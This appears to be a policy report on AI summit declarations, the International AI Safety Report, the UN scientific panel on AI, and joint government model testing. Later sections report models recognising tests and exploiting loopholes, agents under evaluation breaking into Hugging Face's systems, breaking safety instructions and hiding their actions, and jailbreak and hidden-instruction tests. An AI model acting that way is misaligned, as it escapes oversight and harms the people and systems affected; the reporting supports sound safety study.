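The number of countries and organisations backing the New Delhi declaration rose for several days after the summit, so press figures differ. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations on 21 February. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The fullest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), also includes Colombia. It has 90 countries and two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions. An earlier list of 89, from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, includes Bangladesh but not the three Latin American countries.

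The United States, China, Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the declaration. Like most political texts that all seven can accept, it avoids anything contentious. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its closest reference to frontier risks is a short passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", which recommends voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks".

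One phrase in that passage resembles one in the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023 governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The similarity may be a coincidence, but if the drafters adapted the Bletchley sentence, they removed its references to risks and urgency.

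As in Paris, most of the negotiating ended before the leaders met. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials circulated to member states on 10 February, differs from the final text only in small corrections. Delegations had more than a week to object to the missing risk language, but any private objections did not restore it.

### Why the Americans signed this time

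On 20 February, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported the speech while journalists were still waiting for the summit's declaration, whose signatories included the United States.

Kratsios (2026) argued in the full speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, that AI governance had to be local. He said a focus on "safety and speculative risks" would protect established companies and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He accused the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", and criticised international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He went further than Vance, who had still asked for friendlier international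 regimes.

The wording of the New Delhi Declaration makes the speech and the signature easier to reconcile. It does not use the word "governance", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. Governments promised to respect national sovereignty and mostly took note of platforms that are optional to use.

The declaration also avoids much of what Washington had reportedly disliked a year earlier. It does not mention existential risk or the UN's work on AI, and it drops the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". It addresses the environment only in a passage on energy efficiency and AI's demand for natural resources. The Indian drafters may have written it this way to get an American signature, but India also wanted AI investment and a long list of endorsers, so it had its own reasons to keep the text uncontroversial.

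The Brookings commentary *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the signature might show some openness to non-binding cooperation. Kratsios said that regulatory frameworks were necessary to earn public trust and announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, but he was talking about American legislation and industry-led standards. The signature is weak evidence of openness to cooperation on frontier risks, because the declaration does not call for any.

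Britain's signature is harder to explain. The New Delhi text has no more practical clarity about global governance than the Paris one and doesn't discuss national security, so both British objections to the Paris statement would have applied again. The government may have changed its view of what such declarations are for. It may also have found it easier to sign because the United States was going to, although Britain insisted in Paris that the American position had played no part in its decision.

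### Did signatures rise because the risk content thinned?

The five texts only partly support the idea that risk language weakens as more parties sign. Between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, the number of parties rose from 29 to 92 and the risk language disappeared. But the Seoul leaders' declaration has the fewest signatories of the five and little about risk, while the Seoul ministers' statement has more about risk than the Bletchley Declaration and almost as many signatories. The main change in the language came in Paris, when the host, the agenda, the American government and the guest list had all changed within a year. Five texts are too few to separate the effects of these changes.

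The number of signatures also grew in large part because more governments were invited. Britain invited fewer than 30 governments, while France and India each welcomed about 100 countries. Part of the increase in Paris also comes from how signatories are counted. Of the 58 countries on the Canadian list, 34 had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration or either Seoul text, but 21 of those are EU member states, which the EU had already represented at Bletchley Park, leaving only 13 that were entirely new.

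There is also little evidence that strong language keeps countries away. Every government on the Bletchley list accepted the word "catastrophic", including China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The only known government objection to such wording is the reported American condition on existential risk, and the United States then refused to sign a statement that met that condition. Nobody knows how Bangladesh or Peru would have responded to a sentence about loss of control, because the draft India circulated did not contain one.

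#### The case for a broad text

Some people think the change was an improvement. In *The Paris AI Summit*, an article for Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats. They thought the Paris statement reflected concerns that countries shared, such as human rights, sustainability, inclusivity and the future of work. On this view, the Bletchley Declaration expressed the priorities of a few rich countries, and a statement about jobs is closer to the problems most governments face. In New Delhi, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told NBC News that it was good for the world if people did not see AI only as a race between the United States and China.

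The New Delhi list gives this argument some support. It includes 34 countries that are on none of the earlier lists, among them Bangladesh, Colombia, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Peru, Russia and Tanzania. None of the 34 belongs to the EU, so all of them are new additions. Before 2026 these governments had taken no position on any aspect of AI at a summit. They now have reason to expect an invitation to Geneva. They also have officials who have cleared a text, whom a host could contact if it wanted a wider agreement on frontier risks.

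The argument is weak because endorsing open-source tools and training for workers, as the newcomers have done, does not move a government towards a common position on biological weapons or loss of control. If the broad texts were drawing countries towards agreement on frontier risks, some of the new signatories should have later joined the Bletchley Declaration, which remained open after the meeting. The UK government's list, last updated just after the Paris summit, shows one later addition, New Zealand, which had already signed the more demanding Seoul ministers' statement.

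The broad declarations have not cancelled the earlier ones. No party has formally withdrawn from the Bletchley Declaration, and 27 of its 29 original parties (all but Nigeria and Türkiye) also endorsed the New Delhi text. About 30 parties, including the two countries with the most capable AI, therefore still have agreed wording on catastrophic harm, but they have not renewed it.

### What a signature reveals about a government

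A signature shows that a government could tolerate a text on the day it signed, and that refusing seemed more trouble than agreeing. Refusing can be diplomatically awkward. LBC noted that Britain's decision not to sign in Paris might look like a snub to President Macron. A government that signed in New Delhi avoided that kind of awkwardness without taking on any obligation, so its signature is very little evidence of what its ministers believe.

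It also reflects the views of the people in office at the time. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the United States was still on the British list two days after Vance's speech in February 2025. By then the list was a poor guide to American policy.

Refusals to sign are also hard to interpret. Britain refused to sign the Paris text, saying it did too little about security, while the United States refused for what seem to have been nearly opposite reasons. Britain's refusal was not a sign of indifference to frontier risks, since the country was running one of the world's most active government bodies for testing AI at the time.

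Signatures are more informative when signatories agree to do something difficult by a set date, because outsiders can then check whether they do it. The Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds is the only good example among the five declarations. Of the 27 countries that endorsed it, 21 signed the Paris statement nine months later, including France, the host. The Paris statement doesn't mention thresholds or explain what happened to the proposals.

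## How does the International AI Safety Report build a common body of evidence?

Governments left severe risks out of the summit declarations after Seoul, but the scientific review they requested at Bletchley Park has continued. This review, the International AI Safety Report, has had two full editions, and experts nominated by 29 countries, including China, advised on the second. It is the summits' main attempt to reach the second degree of agreement, which is agreed evidence. Its writers have considerable freedom from governments, but no government has to accept their findings.

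### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

The British hosts announced the review in November 2023 as the "State of the Science" report. They soon renamed it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, according to *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024) dates the interim version to May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

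The research moved too fast for an annual report, so the team published two short updates in late 2025. *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025), published in November, covered safeguards. Developers had become better at training models to resist attacks, but a skilled attacker with ten attempts could still get past the safeguards about half the time. Models that anyone can download were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

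The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its subject to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They added forecasts of what AI will be able to do, prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute, and OECD scenarios for 2030.

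The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, and Qiao and colleagues were still citing it in October 2026. If nothing replaces it before the Geneva summit, ministers will be relying on eighteen-month-old evidence. A study cited by the UN's scientific panel on AI in July 2026 found that the length of some software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double at least twice in eighteen months.

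### Who writes it, and who has the last word?

The British government commissioned the report and still provides most of its staff. The 2026 edition lists fourteen people in the secretariat, nine from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, which Bengio founded. Britain also owns the copyright. It had agreed with the other countries to run the secretariat only until they found "a suitable long-term international home" (UK government, 2025), but the secretariat was still in the British institute a year later. This arrangement gives the report steady support, but the British government alone could end it by cutting the budget.

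The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for producing the report. The chair decides what the report covers and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The rules require a breadth of views and the publication of contributors' names, but no government or outside committee has to confirm the chair's choices. These rules formally covered only the first report, but the team described much the same process for the 2026 edition.

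Bengio has used this power to recruit people who disagree with him. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who shares many of Bengio's fears about AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued for treating AI as a normal technology. Two advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. This is a good range, though a different chair could choose a narrower group under the same rules.

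Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the EU, the OECD and the UN. Under the 2024 rules, members meet at least twice while a report is being prepared and give only technical feedback on drafts. They cannot approve or block the text. According to the UK government's membership list of July 2025, members will also promote the findings in their own countries. Companies and civil society groups also comment. The 18 industry reviewers of the 2026 edition include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but no Chinese company.

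Suppose the draft includes a warning that open models are hard to control after release, and a panel member from a country whose companies publish such models thinks the warning is too strong. The chair and secretariat first look for wording that the whole panel can accept. If they fail, the chair decides. If the chair keeps the warning, it stays in the report even if the member's government dislikes it. The member sees a near-final version and can have a differing view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

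The rules also forbid policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to take part. A country that wants strict regulation and one that wants none can both nominate an expert without endorsing either approach. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, told China Daily that policymakers should try to understand the situation better "regardless of where you stand on various policy questions". The drawback is that the report cannot include advice on which findings governments should act on.

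### How the climate panel handles governments

The British government said that similar bodies had inspired the rules, and its announcement named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Like the AI report, the IPCC reviews existing research and avoids recommending policies, but it gives governments a much larger role. Scientists write the long chapters, and government delegates then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues call this the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem" in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026).

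Under the IPCC's procedure, the dispute over open models would go differently. A delegate could object to the sentence in front of the other governments, and all the governments would have to agree on a version or leave it out of the summary. The authors would be there to stop delegates from contradicting the science, but they could not force governments to keep an unwelcome sentence.

Line-by-line approval of a summary is valuable to governments because ministers whose delegations approved it can hardly dispute its findings in the next negotiation. By contrast, a minister who dislikes a passage in the International AI Safety Report can dismiss it as Bengio's opinion. The disclaimer in the 2026 edition supports that response, as it states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

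Bengio's method suits a subject that changes this fast better than the IPCC's does. The team published the 2026 edition about two months after its cut-off for evidence, whereas a full IPCC assessment takes several years. Line-by-line approval would probably also have weakened the passages on loss of control, given what happened to that phrase in the summit declarations.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise for the UN. A council would try to approve each report by consensus and, if that failed, could approve it by a two-thirds majority. The same majority could change the wording. No single government could then block a report. But the outvoted minority could include the United States or China, and a finding that either had voted against would be a poor basis for an agreement on frontier AI.

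### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues report most confidently on harms that have already happened. The table below follows their executive summary.

| Risk | What they report | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images | Harm is well documented | How common and how severe it is |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing | How far real-world use, not yet widespread, will grow |
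| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI; in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far the need for materials still holds people back |
| Unreliable systems | Models invent facts, write faulty code and give bad advice | How to make them reliable enough for many high-stakes uses |
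| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities, but are improving in relevant areas | Whether tests would detect dangerous capabilities |
| Jobs | No effect on total employment; some signs of lower demand for early-career workers | How large future effects will be |
| Human autonomy | Early evidence that relying on AI weakens critical thinking | The wider effects, since the evidence is still early |

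The statement that current systems could not cause a loss of control is one of the firmest in the summary, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. If tests can miss dangerous capabilities, they are weak evidence that a model has none. The judgement was reasonable at the time because there was other evidence, such as the basic mistakes that AI agents still made on long tasks in 2025. It will need checking again with each generation of models.

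The summary gives no probability that anyone will use AI to build a biological weapon, or that people will lose control of an AI system by a given date. It also gives no probabilities for its AI capabilities outlook, which says that progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. That range covers nearly everything that could happen. The IPCC is more precise, using "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%.

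The summary also doesn't name or recommend a threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable, though it describes the safety frameworks in which companies set their own. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian technology minister, wrote in a foreword that risk management worldwide was still immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

The missing numbers are the kind the two invented governments disagreed about in the earlier example on biological weapons, such as the share of would-be attackers who could get the materials. Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to assess how much such barriers matter, so both governments could accept the whole summary and keep their own estimates. A precise figure with little data behind it would mislead people, but experts can give a wide range and explain why it is wide. That would at least show governments how far apart their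 estimates are.

### Why the United States did not back it

The United States supported the first edition but not the second. Thirty countries nominated members of the advisory panel in 2025, while the 2026 list has 29 countries and does not include the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on drafts but then declined to support the final version. The Department of Commerce, which the first edition had named, did not respond when a journalist asked why.

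American officials may have objected to the content or wanted to avoid another international project. The second explanation is plausible because the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. But the officials had commented on drafts, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had no interest in the project.

The refusal had little effect on the text, because no country had a veto. Under the IPCC's procedure, an American delegation could have held up the summary or bargained over every sentence about frontier risk. The report also still draws on American expertise, since the writing group includes researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, and the largest American developers reviewed drafts. But the government with the most direct power over those developers has no stake in the report's conclusions.

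China has taken part more fully than the United States. It has a nominee on the advisory panel, and Chinese scientists are among the senior advisers. Although Britain and its allies kept China out of the testing plan at Bletchley Park, it was still in the evidence project two years later, by which time the United States had left. A seat on the panel is a modest commitment, since a country can comment without accepting the result, but it means that a Chinese expert has seen the draft findings and had a chance to dispute them.

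### A second panel at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to set up its own scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Its 40 members come from every region and serve for three years in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called it the first "global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

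Governments argued about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted a limited channel for guiding it and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any such channel. Both positions make sense, because a country with few AI researchers can expect little influence over a purely scientific body and so needs a diplomatic route more than a country with many does. In the end Guterres proposed the panel's members and the General Assembly appointed them.

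The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China and Russia voted in favour. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine abstained after complaining of a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The United States distanced itself from both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report that month, as its vote came within two weeks of the report's publication. Two Americans still serve on the panel, as do two Chinese experts.

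The members first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The report covers far more than frontier risks, including schools, farming, languages, human rights and children's safety. Its main warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with AI capabilities and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", though the members attach no probability to such outcomes. They list the malicious use of biology among the questions on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They write that AI is lowering the expertise needed for a biological attack, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood.

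The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that government experts assessing frontier models mostly see the data that developers choose to share. Developers also set their own risk thresholds, with no standard tests or outside verification. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so an international report may be the only serious assessment available to them.

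The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military matters, so the panel cannot assess AI weapons or the military side of chemical and biological risks. This limit handicaps its work on frontier risks, because a model that can find flaws in software is useful to both criminals and armies. The rules for the International AI Safety Report contain no such limit.

### Is the UN panel independent?

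Tucker and four colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the UN panel's independence a week after the report came out. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and it does not declare the members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They want members to publish their interests and a standing committee to deal with conflicts of interest. They also want the panel separated from its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate.

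The panel's report already addresses part of this criticism. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and drafting staff answer to the panel on content. But this promise doesn't reveal who employs a member or what shares the member owns. One member is a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society group, had wanted to bar anyone with industry backing, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. That rule would have excluded many of the people who know frontier models best. Tucker and colleagues are right to ask for published declarations of interests, which would exclude far fewer experts.

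They also complain that the panel smoothed over its disagreements. Its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, yet the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The complaint is only partly fair, because the chapter on economics sets out widely differing forecasts and contrasts American data on young workers with Danish data that show almost no effect. But the report gives no comparable range of views on loss of control, although scientists disagree sharply about it. The International AI Safety Report has a better procedure, because its panel members can have their dissent recorded.

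They also object that the panel criticises safety tests run by developers but relies on developers' evidence for many of its own claims. Some of that evidence is easy to check. When Anthropic reports that its model found a 27-year-old flaw in a public operating system, other programmers can look at the code. A company's account of how its own model behaved in a private test is harder to check, and the panel doesn't explain how it allows for that.

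The objection about priorities is the weakest. Tucker and colleagues think the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk and says much less about everyday harms, and they link this emphasis to the research interests of prominent members. But only two of the eight sections in the main chapter on evidence deal mostly with the capabilities and control of advanced systems. The other six cover subjects such as market concentration, neglected languages, false information and children's rights. The criticism fits the publicity better, since both the official summary and Bengio's statement at the launch concentrated on capabilities advancing faster than safeguards.

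Bengio's other activities make this harder to settle. On 23 September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions. He called for immediate action in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, though both panels are supposed to stay neutral on policy. A government that dislikes the findings can point to the speech and treat the reports as part of a campaign, even though scientists are entitled to political opinions and few people know the evidence as well as he does.

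### Do two reports strengthen the evidence or split it?

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues cover a narrow subject in depth, and they say they narrowed it partly to complement the UN's work. The UN panel covers more subjects and has a mandate from a body in which every state has a vote. This mandate matters for the 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that a UN agency found were taking no part in major discussions of AI governance. Their governments have little reason to defer to a review that Britain commissioned, but many of them voted for the UN panel.

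Agreement between the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report is weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had worked separately. Both reports describe the evidence dilemma and warn that models can recognise tests, but the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report as a source for several of its main points, including that dilemma. Bengio leads both projects, and two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were also senior advisers to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. People from Mila also worked on both projects, according to Mila's announcement.

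The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel already differ in small ways. In February, the report used "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In September, the UN panel used the term more broadly, for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which covers many more cases.

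The difference matters for the UN panel's first thematic brief, which concerns an incident in the summer of 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release about the brief, all three conditions for a loss of control were present: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. People stopped the incident, so it falls outside the February definition. Whether it meets the September one depends on what counts as "reliably". Two ministers could read the same facts and disagree about whether a loss of control had taken place because their advisers had used different reports.

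The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. The immediate lesson of the incident was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. This goes further than the February edition, which is reasonable because the evidence had changed.

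For now, having two reports helps more than it hurts. The UN panel reaches more governments, and it has shown with its brief that it can respond to an incident within months. If the two reports disagreed on something important, governments could pick whichever suits them. Using the same definitions would remove one needless cause of disagreement. The next UN report is due before a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report* page on the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Geneva summit is a month later, so ministers could arrive with recent evidence even if no new International AI Safety Report has appeared.

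### Have governments used the findings?

Governments have publicised the reports more than they have relied on them. Australia's industry department publishes the 2026 edition on its website and names the scientist who represented the country on the advisory panel. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the UN panel's report served as background for the first UN Global Dialogue in July. Neither example shows a government changing a decision because of a finding.

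The signs of interest in China come mainly from experts and state media. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. An official news agency would probably not have carried the warning if the leadership considered the subject unwelcome. Qiao and colleagues cite both international reports, as well as a risk management framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the research group Concordia AI. Chinese specialists therefore use the same evidence as their foreign colleagues. But Qiao and colleagues sort the risks into their own five categories instead of the three in the International AI Safety Report, and their citations do not show that Chinese regulators have adopted either scheme.

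In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Vaishnaw wrote that safety and security "remain critical priorities" and praised the report's practical approaches, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Two weeks later his government presented the New Delhi declaration, which contains no such thresholds. In both Paris and New Delhi, governments had a current scientific review of frontier risks that they had helped to prepare, but the text they agreed on did not use its findings on those risks.

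## Can governments measure frontier risks together?

An international review can only assess tests that somebody has already run. At Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, Sunak's small group of governments planned to run some tests themselves. Government institutes have since run three joint exercises and learned a good deal about why two laboratories get different scores from the same model. But they didn't design any of these exercises to establish whether a model was too dangerous to release.

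### What the Bletchley statement promised

Ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed the testing statement. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They accepted that frontier models need to be tested for harmful capabilities before and after release. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding.

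The plan published by the UK government made each government responsible for ensuring that outsiders tested models developed in its country. Governments would share the outcomes, when safe, with other countries where the model would be available. They would also exchange staff, work towards shared test methods and develop shared standards "in due course".

Most of the leading developers are American, so this arrangement gave the most important tests to the United States and left countries such as Italy and Singapore to wait for the results. The statement set no deadline for a company to hand over a model. No government committed to accepting another's findings, which governments would have to do to measure risks together.

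### The institutes and their network

In 2023, few governments had staff who could test a frontier model. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, announced a similar body on 1 November. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts the two institutes among the summit's major concrete results. The British institute built one of the world's largest safety testing teams, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It also published free testing software and signed a cooperation agreement with the Americans.

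In late 2024 the two institutes came close to what the statement had planned. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, using what they called "separate but complementary tests" (quoted in MLex, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results*, 2024). They then had a limited period of access to OpenAI's o1 and gave the company their first findings before it released the model (US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). Separate tests cover more ground, but they can't show whether two institutes would get the same answer from the same test. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that an updated version might give different results, and that readers should not take the findings as a verdict on whether any system was safe.

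Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. All except Kenya had backed the Bletchley testing statement. Germany and Italy had also backed it, but they are not members in their own right, and China has never joined. In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) saw the first real signs of collaboration in November but had doubts about the American institute's future. Hersey also thought Britain seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to submit their models.

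Both founding institutes later dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network also dropped the word in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

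That doesn't explain why the new name leaves out the word "safety". American politics is a likely reason, given what Vance had told the Paris summit, though the announcement doesn't mention it. The new name describes the work accurately. The members measure what models can do, and a government that dislikes talk of catastrophic risk can take part in that.

### Three joint exercises

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Institutes |
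|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a multilingual test | 14 in the multilingual test | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Languages, presented February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Requests involving privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards; hacking tasks | 10 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain; American input on the hacking tasks |
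| AI agents, published July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks; two unnamed open models for hacking | Multi-step tasks using software tools | 9 for fraud and data leaks | The same nine, without the United States |

#### The pilot: one model and three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes began with easy material so that they could concentrate on method. Each gave Meta's Llama 3.1 a standard set of school mathematics problems after showing it eight worked examples. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

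The three teams then exchanged code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and to limits on how much text the model could write. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. Under the original settings, Singapore's measured error rate had been more than two and a half times as high.

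Debugging did not remove the differences on the reading test, which included some questions that the text did not answer. Britain scored the model at 73.3 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. The American team let the model reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions.

None of these scores was wrong. The British figure is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one to what a determined user could get. If a rule had set a limit at 80, the same model would have exceeded it in the American test but not in the British one. Readers could not have foreseen this from the published margins of error, which were less than half a point each and covered chance variation but not the choice of method.

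#### Translation and scoring

For the next exercise, institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether safeguards work outside English. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgements. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the two tested models gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, without identifying which was which.

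Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. But the models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

The AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal advice but explained what the test would need. The AI judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer did not.

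Some disagreements came from differences between countries' laws. A Canadian team reviewed the Cantonese answers as if the users were Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the models to infringe the copyright of a T. S. Eliot poem, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so no answer could infringe it there. Two institutes could therefore follow the same instructions and correctly reach opposite results.

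In the hacking part of the exercise, the institutes agreed on their prompts and software before they started. They then spent much less time reconciling results than they had in the pilot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

#### Agents are harder to test

An AI agent can send an email or move money, not just describe how to do it, so testers have to judge a whole sequence of actions. For the fraud and data-leak tests, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools that had no effect outside the test. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the better agent and 23% for the other. These rates are much lower than those in the language exercise, although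 the models and tasks were different.

An agent failed if it did something harmful, but also if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate its tools. The French institute therefore thought a single pass rate across all the tasks was extremely difficult to interpret.

Scoring also became less reliable. One AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. For example, the judges classified a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. People also could not always agree on whether sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name was a leak or normal practice. Korean testers found that a larger model did worse on fraud than its smaller version, but they couldn't tell whether it was less safe or the judge had mislabelled the answers.

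The Canadian team found that one agent seemed better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material in Farsi than in English. Closer inspection showed that the agents were often just less able to use the tools they needed to carry out the instructions in Farsi. A government that relied on the scores alone could have mistaken this inability for resistance. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

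Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two other models. Each institute varied different settings, such as the instructions, the tools and the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. Most of these changes made little difference, and agents solved almost no extra tasks when allowed to process 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 2.5 million. A higher temperature made one model less successful, but it is unclear which, because Seah and colleagues name one model in their analysis and the other in their closing summary.

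The choice of test mattered far more than the settings. With the standard setup, the better model succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on one set of puzzles and a tenth on a harder set.

Faulty test environments also affected the scores. Signs of technical faults, such as files that would not download, appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On about half of the easier puzzles, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so two institutes that ran each puzzle only once could easily get different results by chance.

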